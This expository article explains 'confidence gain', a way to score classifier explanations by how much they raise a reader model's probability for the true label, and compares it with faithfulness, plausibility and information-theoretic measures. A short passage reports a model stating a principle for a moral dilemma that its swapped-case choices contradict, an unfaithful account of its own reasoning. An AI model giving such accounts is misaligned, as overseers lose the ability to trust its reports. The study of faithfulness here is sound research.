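# Scoring an explanation by how much it raises a classifier's confidence in the correct label

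## Classifiers, explanations and what it means to score them

Confidence gain is a score for explanations of a classifier's decisions. A classifier is a model, such as a spam filter, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To compute the score, a researcher records the probability a model gives the correct class, then appends the explanation to the input and measures how much that probability rises. The score has no single originator or agreed name, so "confidence gain" is only a working label.

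A high score means that the explanation raised a model's confidence in the correct label. Researchers often want to know instead whether the explanation describes how the classifier reached its decision, and a high score may or may not help answer that. Distinguishing the two questions requires terms that researchers do not use consistently.

### Classes, probabilities and log-odds

Natural language inference is a standard task for text classifiers. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected written explanations from crowd workers for a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. One pair, labelled a contradiction, has the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the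 track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard".

Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class, and the probabilities sum to one. For the race-dog pair, a classifier might give 0.70 to contradiction, 0.20 to neutral and 0.10 to entailment. It predicts the class with the highest probability. A language model can also classify without special training. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, prompted models from the Llama 2 family with twenty solved examples and recorded the probability each model gave to the words naming the classes.

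They looked at probabilities as well as answers because a shift from 49 to 51 percent can change the answer, while a far larger shift, from 1 to 49 percent, may not change it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, counted right and wrong answers instead because the probabilities from their model, T5, were uncalibrated. Answers given a probability of 0.9, for example, were not necessarily right nine times in ten.

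Probabilities also convert to log-odds. The odds of a class are its probability p divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.70 gives odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of about 0.85. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, lower probabilities give negative values, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The reverse conversion is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log-odds. Log-odds stretch both ends of the probability scale. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while the same ten-point rise from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. A score in log-odds therefore gives an explanation much more credit for raising a probability that is already close to 1 than for an equal rise near 0.5.

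### Highlights and free text, before and after the answer

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of textual explanations, which come in three kinds, namely highlights, free text and structured explanations. Structured explanations follow a prescribed format, such as a chain of facts.

A highlight is a selection of words, phrases or sentences from the input. For the race-dog pair, it could consist of "track" and "yard". People can mark highlights by hand, while software usually produces them by scoring each word's importance, for example by deleting the word and measuring how the model's output changes. Sun (2026) describes this method and several others in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A free-text explanation is newly written prose that may contain words and facts missing from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give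 this one for the race dog: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence of the pair contains this general knowledge, so a highlight could only suggest it. Siegel and colleagues chose to study free text partly because a model may draw on such background knowledge to reach its prediction. Many papers use the word "rationale" for both highlights and free-text explanations.

Explanations also differ in whether the model writes them before or after choosing a label. Camburu and colleagues built a system of each kind. In PredictAndExplain, a network chose a label and then wrote an explanation starting from that label. In ExplainThenPredict, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences and a separate network chose a label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from about 84 percent to just under 82 percent when the explanation came first, but the explanations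 improved. The researchers graded samples by hand and judged about 35 percent correct for PredictAndExplain, 50 percent for the plain version of ExplainThenPredict, and 64 percent for a version with an attention mechanism, which lets the network weigh individual words of the input. The comparison is imperfect because they had selected PredictAndExplain for the accuracy of its labels and the ExplainThenPredict versions for the quality of their text.

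Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out steps before it answers, is an explain-first design. Because the steps come first, they can influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterward can at most describe the cause correctly. But the steps may not have influenced the answer. Sun notes that a coherent chain of steps may still justify an answer after the fact without reflecting the factors that produced it.

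### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. They worry that a judge who sees a convincing explanation of why a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend may assume the explanation is faithful. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could then do more harm than any other kind.

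A third quality is usefulness, meaning how much an explanation helps a given reader reach the correct label. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured it with human readers. Five people answered a question, saw an explanation from a language model, and answered again. The researchers called the explanation useful only if the majority answer went from wrong to right. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, about 18 percent of the explanations met this standard. Another 35 percent left the majority with a wrong answer. For the remaining 47 percent, the majority was right both before and after, so the researchers could not determine what the explanation contributed. The definition remains more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to explanations today because the study used GPT-3 and two versions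 of T5, all far weaker than current models.

Other authors use these words differently. Sun's "utility" covers any goal a user may have, including deciding when to distrust the model. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) treat a model as the reader and define "predictive utility" as the change in its task performance when the solved examples in a prompt come with explanations. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that terms are inconsistent across the wider field, where researchers use the same term for different quantities and several terms for the same quantity.

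The race dog example shows that an explanation can have some of the three qualities without the others. Natural language inference datasets contain accidental regularities, and Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that received only the hypothesis chose the right label 67 percent of the time. Suppose a classifier has learned such a regularity and predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "yard". The sentence about race tracks and yards is then plausible, and useful to a reader who had not seen the conflict, but it is unfaithful because the track played no part in the prediction. "The hypothesis contains the word 'yard'" would be faithful, but few people would find it convincing, and it would not help anyone who did not already know about the quirk. A third explanation, "the track may be in his yard", could persuade some readers and lead them to the wrong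 label.

*Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper that introduced a widely used method for producing highlights, examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The paper traces the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, 99 percent of them under "Atheism". This explanation was informative about the classifier because it was so implausible as a reason for the label.

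As an example of the opposite case, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounds reasonable but does not fit the behaviour. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a less dramatic mismatch, in which a language model had to sort points in a plane and state its rule. In 4 of 20 tasks, its predictions largely matched the data, but the rule it stated sounded plausible and implied a different boundary.

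### Whose confidence, and in which class

Scoring an explanation can involve two models. The explained model is the classifier whose prediction the explanation should account for. The reader model receives the explanation, and the researcher measures its confidence. Mayne and colleagues kept the two roles separate. They collected answers and explanations from 18 explained models, and five reader models then tried to predict how each would answer a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. One model can fill both roles, but even then the measurement comes from a second run on a longer input, which the model may process differently from how it made its original prediction.

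The result also depends on the reader. An explanation can add little for a reader that already recognises the contradiction in the race-dog pair. Joshi and colleagues avoided natural language inference for a related reason and chose tasks on which people did not already outperform the models.

The true class, also called the gold label, is the one the dataset records as correct. The predicted class is the one the model being explained gives, right or wrong. Confidence gain uses the true class, while studies of simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output, use the predicted class. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, participants saw a "robot" answer one question and had to predict its answer to a follow-up. They were instructed to set aside their own view of the correct answer.

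The distinction between the two classes matters only when the classifier is wrong, because otherwise they coincide. If the classifier labels the race-dog pair neutral, the sentence about race tracks may still raise a reader model's probability for contradiction, giving it a positive confidence gain, but it cannot be the reason for the prediction of "neutral". Dhaini and colleagues created this situation deliberately by picking examples that a model had answered wrongly and having the same model write new explanations for the correct answers, to serve as corrections in later prompts. This is a sensible way to get useful text, but the explanations support answers the model had not given, so they cannot account for its original predictions.

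### Why researchers want automatic scores

Researchers usually cannot grade an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with a correct explanation because, as Sun puts it, a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth. Human judges cannot assess faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can judge plausibility and usefulness, but studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and Sun notes that researchers often run them on only a small subset of explanations. Subhash and colleagues see computable properties as a first check that takes few resources and can identify promising methods before a user study.

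For some years, researchers usually took the shortcut of comparing a model's explanation with one a person had written. They most often used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words. Camburu and colleagues found that BLEU scores barely separated good explanations from bad. A third person's explanation, scored against those of two others, got 22.51. Their PredictAndExplain model got 22.40, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. Joshi and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares meaning more loosely, and found that its scores had almost no association with usefulness (0.041 and 0.055 on their two datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1).

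A better measure of similarity would not solve the problem. People can justify the same label in several valid ways, particularly on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that using a single reference explanation makes one of these the standard for all. A more serious problem is that the human explanation justifies the true class, whatever the model predicted. Hase and colleagues note that when the true label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation in favour of A gets the higher BLEU score, although it contradicts the model's prediction. Highlights have the same problem. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, treat agreement with human-marked words as a measure of plausibility, which leaves open whether the model relied on those words.

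Two kinds of test use a model's probabilities to score an explanation. The first adds the explanation to the input and measures how much the reader model's probability for the true class rises, which is the confidence gain. The second deletes the highlighted words, or keeps only those words, and measures how much the explained model's probability for its predicted class falls. DeYoung and colleagues call these two versions comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sun observes that researchers cannot apply tests of the second kind directly to free-text explanations, because the tests need something in the input to delete.

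## How the confidence gain is computed

With p standing for the reader model's probability, the formula for the confidence gain is

gain = p(true class | input, explanation) − p(true class | input)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a reader model gives contradiction a probability of 0.70 when it receives only the race-dog pair, and 0.90 when the sentence about race tracks and yards follows the pair. The gain is 0.20. If the misleading sentence "the track may be in his yard" follows the pair instead and lowers the probability to 0.45, the gain is −0.25. No explanation can produce a gain above 0.30 in this example, because the probability starts at 0.70 and cannot exceed 1.

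Several published scores share this form. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) write it as an evaluator's performance with the input and the explanation, minus its performance with the input alone, although their own score replaces the bare input with a sentence that already contains the label. In research on explanations, "contribution" usually refers to parts of the input, so it is a poor name for this difference. Shapley values, for example, divide a prediction among the input's words by adding each word to many combinations of the others and averaging the change, whereas the confidence gain scores one added text as a whole.

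### The procedure

The researcher chooses a reader model and a fixed input format with a place for the explanation. The reader then classifies every example in the dataset twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and the researcher averages the confidence gains.

In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) turned five datasets into multiple-choice questions so that differences in layout would not affect comparisons between them. For the race-dog pair, the input is a question about the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, followed by the three classes as numbered choices, a separator, the word "because" and the explanation.

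When answers are longer than a class name, the score has to account for their length. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Long answers therefore get low probabilities even when the model is confident. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens. But the later tokens of an answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so an explanation that makes the correct first token nearly certain may barely raise the average.

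### Probability, log-probability, log-odds or accuracy

The researcher can also compute the difference on another scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two explanations. The table gives the gain for three changes in the probability of the true class.

| Change in probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.41 |
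| 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.70 |

The first two changes, from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.89 to 0.99, are equal when measured in probability. In log-probability the first is larger, because that scale depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old, and 0.60 is 1.2 times 0.50 while 0.99 is only about 1.11 times 0.89. In log-odds the second is about six times as large as the first, because it cuts the total probability of the wrong classes from 0.11 to 0.01.

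If the reader's probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule implies that the gain in log-odds is the logarithm of how many times likelier the explanation is to appear when the true class holds than when it does not. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 takes an explanation that is 1.5 times likelier under the true class, and moving from 0.89 to 0.99 takes one that is about 12 times likelier. The gain therefore measures the strength of the evidence, whatever the reader's starting probability. However, a small error in a probability near 1 causes a large error in the score.

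Log-probability gives too much weight to changes near zero. The change from 0.01 to 0.02 leaves the reader giving the true class almost no chance, yet it scores higher than the other two changes. Losses also have no limit. A fall from 0.50 to 0.001 lowers the score by 6.2, while a perfect explanation could raise it by only 0.69 from the same starting point, so it takes about nine perfect explanations to cancel one very bad one. The problem is worse with perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores reasoning steps by how much they reduce the perplexity of the correct answer. On this scale, the change from 0.01 to 0.02 is a reduction of 50, and the change from 0.50 to 0.60 is a reduction of 0.33.

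Accuracy does not reflect shifts in probability that leave the reader's answer unchanged, but it is the most common choice in older work, partly because it does not require calibrated probabilities. A plain difference in probability seems the safest for comparing explanations one by one, because no single example can dominate the average. The link to information theory requires the log-probability scale.

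### Readers trained with and without explanations

A classifier may handle an appended explanation badly because its training data contained no explanations. The researcher can leave the classifier unchanged ("frozen") or train it on examples that contain explanations.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained one T5 model, with 220 million parameters, to predict the correct label from the input alone, and another to predict it from the input and a human explanation. Their score, Rationale Quality, is the second model's accuracy minus the first's. They used it to compare explanations from two kinds of system. One kind wrote its label and explanation together, and the other learned to write explanations without being given labels. Besides e-SNLI, they used two versions of CoS-E, a collection of human explanations for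 multiple-choice commonsense questions. The table gives accuracy in percent and the scores in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy without explanations | Human explanations | Written with a label | Written without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | +7.77 | −0.86 | −1.63 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.16 | +21.26 | −6.21 | −12.11 |
| CoS-E, five options | 61.75 | +19.09 | −6.06 | −12.77 |

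Taking the first column into account changes how the human scores compare. The e-SNLI reader could gain at most 9.05 points, and the explanations produced 86 percent of that gain. They produced 69 percent of the possible gain on the three-option version of CoS-E and 50 percent on the five-option version. e-SNLI therefore has the least helpful human explanations of the three by raw score, but the most helpful by share of errors removed.

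The negative scores are harder to interpret. A system that predicts the wrong label tends to write an explanation for that label, which lowers the reader's confidence in the correct one. The system that wrote labels and explanations together was right on only about 65 percent of the three-option questions, so this could happen often. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from a low score whether poor explanations or poor predictions caused it. They used true labels because, in other experiments, they added heavy noise to the model, and its output often broke down so badly that a reader could no longer predict it. The automatic score agreed with the hand score on 82.5 percent of the examples that one of the researchers also scored by hand.

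Yao and colleagues measured the gain both ways and added the results. Their helpfulness score, TREU, has two parts:

TREU = (A − C) + (B − C)

Here A is the accuracy of a reader trained and tested with explanations, B the accuracy of a reader trained without them but tested with them, and C the accuracy of a reader that never receives any. The score can range from −2 to 2. All the explanations came from people. The results for T5, in percentage points, are:

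| Dataset | Accuracy without explanations (C) | Gain after training (A − C) | Gain without training (B − C) | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | +41.7 | +17.4 | +59.1 |
| CoS-E, five options | 60.8 | +19.5 | +0.2 | +19.7 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.5 | +18.3 | −5.0 | +13.3 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | +7.4 | −23.1 | −15.7 |
| ComVE | 88.0 | +6.9 | −35.3 | −28.4 |

ECQA has longer explanations for the same kind of question as CoS-E, and ComVE asks which of two sentences defies common sense. On e-SNLI and ComVE, the same explanations helped a trained reader but badly hurt an untrained one. The gains after training seem reliable, since they are close to what Wiegreffe and colleagues had found with the same model (on e-SNLI, 7.4 points compared with their 7.77). The losses without training probably reflect the reader's difficulty with the added text more than any fault in the explanations.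 Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confused the readers, because accuracy on neutral pairs fell by more than 40 percent, and people often explain a neutral pair by stating what the premise does not imply.

On ECQA and the three-option CoS-E, readers trained with explanations on a small part of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, which suggests that they had learned to use explanations rather than picked up new facts. Readers trained with explanations also did worse than ordinary readers when the explanations were missing. Using such a reader to measure accuracy both with and without explanations would therefore lower the starting accuracy and inflate the gain.

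Yao and colleagues argue for the combined score because it ranked the five datasets in the same order with T5 and with another model, BART, while the gain without training did not. This evidence is weak because the change in order comes from a 1.4-point difference between e-SNLI and ComVE on BART, and TREU itself separates the two versions of CoS-E on BART by only 1.1 points. The sum also hides the change of sign on e-SNLI, which is the most interesting result, so the two parts are better reported separately.

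Training can also distort the probabilities. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama 2 models with and without explanations and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the five tasks where explanations helped calibration most, the average error was 0.122 before training, 0.506 after training on answers alone, and 0.059 after training on explanations and answers. A log-probability gain computed between the two trained readers would partly measure the overconfidence of the one trained on answers alone. The effect should be smaller on most tasks, but it is a reason to check calibration before comparing retrained readers by any measure except accuracy.

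### Which model reads the explanation

The gain measures how the explanation affects the model that reads it, which can be either the model that made the prediction or a separate one. A large pre-trained model can usually serve as the separate reader without special training.

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) evaluated small models, with 3 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering questions about charts. The reader was a separate model with 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5VL-72B. The measure, called Explainable Information Gain, is the reader's log-probability for the correct answer given the chart and the reasoning, minus its log-probability given the chart without the reasoning. The paper uses it only for evaluation, not as a training reward.

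The experiment compared three versions of the small model. The first was only prompted to reason in a structured way, the second was trained to imitate example solutions, and the third, Chart-RVR, was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based on automatic checks of its answers and reasoning. On PlotQA, a set of questions about scientific plots, their average gains were −2.25, +1.13 and +3.66, in that order. On EvoChart, whose charts differ from the training data, they were −9.13, −6.82 and +0.02. If the logarithms are natural, an average of −9.13 means that the reasoning typically divided the probability of the correct answer by about 9,000.

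That figure is startling because Sinha and colleagues included only questions that the small model had answered correctly. In their appendix, they repeat the measurement with another 72-billion-parameter reader, LLaVA-Next, and all fifteen combinations of model and dataset are positive, including eight that were negative with the first reader. The prompted model's score on EvoChart, for example, rises from −9.13 to +0.16. Chart-RVR still has the highest gain on four of the five datasets and trails by only 0.001 on the fifth, so the ranking depends less on the choice of reader than the size of the gains does.

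The comparison has two further weaknesses. Qwen2.5VL-72B also wrote the example solutions that the two trained models learned from, so it may score reasoning that resembles its own more highly. Each version's average also covers only the questions it answered correctly, so the three averages cover different sets of questions. Scoring only the questions that all three answered correctly would remove the second problem.

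### Following the gain through an explanation

A researcher can also give the reader the explanation one piece at a time and record the probability of the correct answer after each piece. On the probability, log-probability and log-odds scales, the gains from the pieces add up to the gain from the whole explanation. However, each piece's share depends on the order, because a piece gets no credit for what an earlier piece has already made obvious.

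Zhu and colleagues estimated the probability of a correct answer after each token of a model's written reasoning by having the model generate 100 answers and taking the share that were correct. The probability fluctuated for most of the text and then made one sharp turn towards the final answer, although they had expected it to climb gradually as the reasoning broke the problem into steps. Some of the fluctuation may be sampling error. With 100 answers, an estimate near 0.50 has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07. The sharp turn is too large to be sampling error. Sampling also makes the log scales awkward, because if none of the 100 answers is correct, the estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm.

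*Knowledge or Reasoning?* computes a gain for each whole step and averages the gains. When the gains are simple differences in perplexity, the intermediate values cancel, so the average depends only on the first perplexity, the last one and the number of steps. Splitting the same text into twice as many steps would therefore halve the score.

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, instead tracked entropy, which measures how spread out a reader's probabilities are. It is zero when the reader is certain of one answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. Guo had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solve mathematics problems and used the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reader. Entropy fell steadily along solutions that ended in the correct answer. Along incorrect solutions it fell less or, in the harder subjects, stayed flat or rose. These curves are averages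 over many problems, and many sudden drops at different places average out to a gentle slope, so the smooth curves are compatible with the sharp turn that Zhu and colleagues saw.

Guo also tracked the reader's log-probability for the correct answer, the quantity behind the confidence gain, but it did not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The reader was often more confident in the correct answer while reading incorrect solutions. This is a problem for any score of this type, though the study's design may partly explain it. The correct and incorrect solutions were for different problems, with the harder problems among the incorrect ones, and averaging over an answer's tokens can hide a change in the token that matters.

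*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves with a small example that falling entropy is not a safe substitute for the confidence gain. A model starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for the true answer and 0.5 for a wrong one. It then writes one of two words with equal probability. One word raises the probability of the true answer to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases because the model becomes more certain. The word strongly predicts which answer the model will give but carries no information about which answer is true. The average gain in log-probability for the true answer is half of ln(0.9/0.5) plus half of ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.51, and the average gain is exactly zero on the probability and log-odds scales.

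### What an ideal reader would gain

The average gain in log-probability has an exact meaning for an ideal reader, one that always gives the correct probability for each class in light of everything it has received. Let X be the input, Y the true class and E the explanation, all varying from example to example. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average of −ln p(Y | X), or the uncertainty about the class that remains once the input is known. The average gain is then

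average of [ ln p(Y | X, E) − ln p(Y | X) ]

= H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E)

= I(Y; E | X)

The last expression is the conditional mutual information between the class and the explanation, given the input. It measures how much information about the class the explanation adds to the input, and it lies between 0 and H(Y | X). If the correct probabilities for a pair are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the upper limit is about 0.80, and an explanation that stated the true class would reach it.

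Guo estimates the same expression from the reader's own entropies. This estimate is accurate only if the reader's probabilities are accurate. When they aren't, it can be far off, as with the model whose reasoning makes it confident in a random answer.

Suppose a model writes the explanation from the input alone, perhaps with some randomness in its choice of words. The explanation then adds no information about the true class for anyone who knows the input, so p(Y | X, E) equals p(Y | X), and an ideal reader's gain is zero on every example and every scale. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this result to models that diagnose a pupil's misconception in algebra from one question and the pupil's answer. A chain of thought written from only that question and answer adds no information about the misconception, however long it is. The pupil's earlier work or a new answer could add some.

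The result still holds if the model chooses a label first and then explains it, since it chose that label from the input too. It also holds if the explanation draws on general knowledge, such as where race tracks are usually found, because an ideal reader already takes such knowledge into account. It does not hold for the human explanations in e-SNLI, because the people who wrote them knew the correct label and their explanations can reveal it.

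Real models behave very differently from an ideal reader. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on each of four sets of mathematics problems. At test time the model wrote that reasoning from the question alone, so an ideal reader would have gained nothing from it. The improvement shows how much the model could not work out in a single step. However, accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks in the study.

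### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapts information theory to readers with limited computing power. Its main example is an encrypted message. In the standard theory, the encrypted text contains as much information as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary reader can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message increases the information that reader can use, even though it adds none in the standard sense.

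Xu and colleagues' measure, V-information, starts with a set of permitted models, called V, such as all the models that training a particular network could produce. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −ln p(Y | X) that any model in V can achieve. V-information is the reduction in V-entropy when the models are given X, and it equals ordinary mutual information when V includes every possible model. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses it to estimate how hard a dataset is for a given type of model. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same distinction as Xu and colleagues: processing a text adds no information but can make the existing information more usable.

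The confidence gain needs a version that takes the input as given. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied one while studying what the internal layers of language models encode. They trained one predictor on some baseline material plus the material of interest, trained another on the baseline alone, and subtracted. With the input as the baseline and the explanation as the material of interest, the quantity is

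I_V(E → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, E)

This is the average log-probability gain when each of the two readers is the best in the set for the material it receives. An explanation written from the input alone can have a positive value, which shrinks towards zero as the readers become more capable.

Hewitt and colleagues include the baseline in both halves of the comparison because comparing the explanation alone with the input alone would deny the explanation credit for everything that only the input contains. Results from Wiegreffe and colleagues show how large this loss can be. On the five-option CoS-E questions, a reader with only the human explanation and the answer options was right 68.63 percent of the time, about 7 points better than a reader with only the question and options. A reader with all three was 19 points better than the reader with only the question and options.

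A study that retrains its readers and compares their log-probabilities can therefore estimate V-information. Using a frozen reader generally doesn't give a valid estimate, because that reader may be far from the best one in the set for inputs with an explanation attached. This may explain the −23.1 points on e-SNLI, since true V-information is never negative if the set includes readers that ignore the added material, as Xu and colleagues require.

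Individual examples can still have negative values. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, for the simpler case of an input without an explanation, that a negative value means the model would do better to ignore the input. It also notes that an estimate of V-information assumes training and test data of the same kind. Rationale Quality does not meet this condition for machine-written explanations, because its readers were trained only on human-written ones. Its negative averages are therefore not estimates of V-information, and their use of accuracy would rule them out anyway. An average over a selected group of examples, such as those answered correctly, is not an estimate of V-information either.

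Guaranteeing an estimate's accuracy also takes a lot of data. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for ordinary V-information when the log-probabilities stay within a fixed range. With 10,000 examples and no probability below 0.001, one term of that bound alone is about 0.34 at 90 percent confidence, nearly twice the log-probability gain from a rise of 0.50 to 0.60. This is a worst-case figure, and typical errors should be much smaller.

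## Why a useful explanation need not be a faithful one

Even a perfectly accurate confidence gain describes only what the explanation does for a reader. Reading it as a measure of faithfulness takes a further argument, with three premises:

1. Stating a reason that the model relied on will raise its confidence in its prediction.
2. Stating any other reason will not.
3. The true class is the class the model predicted, so a rise in one is a rise in the other.

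If all three conditions hold, the gain is positive exactly when the explanation gives a reason the model relied on. This also requires that the model being explained is the one reading the explanation, because a separate reader's confidence depends on what that reader already knows.

### Methods that reason in a similar way

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, apply a version of this argument to image classifiers. Such a classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and computes a score for each class, called a logit, from them. Their method, FaithTrace, finds the direction in which the features would have to move for the picture to match a given description better. It then measures

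influence = g(z + εv) − g(z)

where z is the features, v the direction, ε a small step and g the logit of the class. Yamauchi and colleagues regard a description with a large positive influence as highly faithful. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, earlier methods had produced "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which fit many birds. FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage".

FaithTrace works inside the classifier, so it does not have to add text to an input that had none. But its influence score measures how the classifier would respond to more of a feature, rather than how much that feature contributed to this prediction. Orange plumage could score highly for a photograph in which no plumage is visible, and some candidate descriptions come from a language model that received only the class name. One of the main comparisons also favours FaithTrace, because FaithTrace chooses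 descriptions by maximising the same quantity that the comparison reports. In that comparison, its top description averaged 0.161 on a ResNet-18 classifier, against 0.062 for the best earlier method.

*FaithLM* (2024) tests whether a language model's explanation is faithful by adding the opposite of the explanation to the question. In its example, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. When the question begins with the statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers "yes". The paper takes this change as evidence that the original explanation, that similar poles push each other away, was faithful. However, a model that had memorised the answer could also change it, because the added statement nearly answers the question. The change therefore shows that the model follows the prompt, without establishing how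 it originally reached "no".

### An X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's marker

A medical image classifier can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from two hospital systems. In one, 34.2 percent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, and in the other 1.2 percent. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neural networks could identify the hospital in more than 99.9 percent of these images. A pneumonia network trained on images from both systems scored 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a similar problem with collapsed lungs, where a classifier can respond to the chest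 drain that doctors insert as treatment.

These results do not show what a network relied on for any one image, so the example below assumes an answer. All its numbers are invented.

A classifier receives an X-ray and an optional line of text, and outputs the probability of pneumonia. Without text, the probability depends only on a marker in the corner of the image. It is 0.80 with Hospital A's marker and 0.10 with Hospital B's. The classifier also learned from written radiology reports, so it responds to sentences about lungs even though it ignores the lungs in the image.

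According to *Walk the Talk?* (2025), faithful explanations often cite concepts that have large causal effects on the model's answer and rarely cite concepts with negligible effects. Here, replacing Hospital A's marker with Hospital B's lowers the probability by 0.70, while erasing a hazy patch from the lungs changes nothing, so a faithful explanation cites the marker and leaves out the haze.

The table gives four cases. Every image has Hospital A's marker, so the classifier always predicts pneumonia, with a probability of 0.80.

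| Patient | Explanation | Faithful? | Probability of the true class | Confidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia | "There is a hazy patch in the right lung." | No | 0.80 to 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Has pneumonia | "The image has Hospital A's marker." | Yes | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0 |
| Does not have pneumonia | "The image has Hospital A's marker, and most patients there have pneumonia." | Yes | 0.20 to 0.12 | −0.08 |
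| Has pneumonia | "The image has Hospital A's marker, and most patients there have pneumonia." | Yes | 0.80 to 0.88 | +0.08 |

The sentence about the hazy patch is true, and a doctor would count it as evidence of pneumonia. It raises the classifier's confidence because it supplies information that the classifier does not extract from the image. But the classifier had already reached 0.80 without it, and would have done so even if the lungs had been clear. This contradicts the premise that a reason raises confidence only if the classifier relied on it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, warn that a model may encode information that it does not use. A translation system, for instance, may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate. Similarly, the X-ray classifier has learned to associate haze with pneumonia, but that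 association played no part in its original prediction and affected its confidence only when the sentence was added.

The bare statement about the marker accurately reports what the classifier relied on, but it adds nothing because the classifier has already taken the marker into account. An ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation written from the input alone for the same reason. So the premise that stating the reasons a classifier relied on raises its confidence also fails. Many real models would probably count the marker twice and become more confident, but that gain would come from a mistake in how they combine evidence, so a model that uses its input well should gain least.

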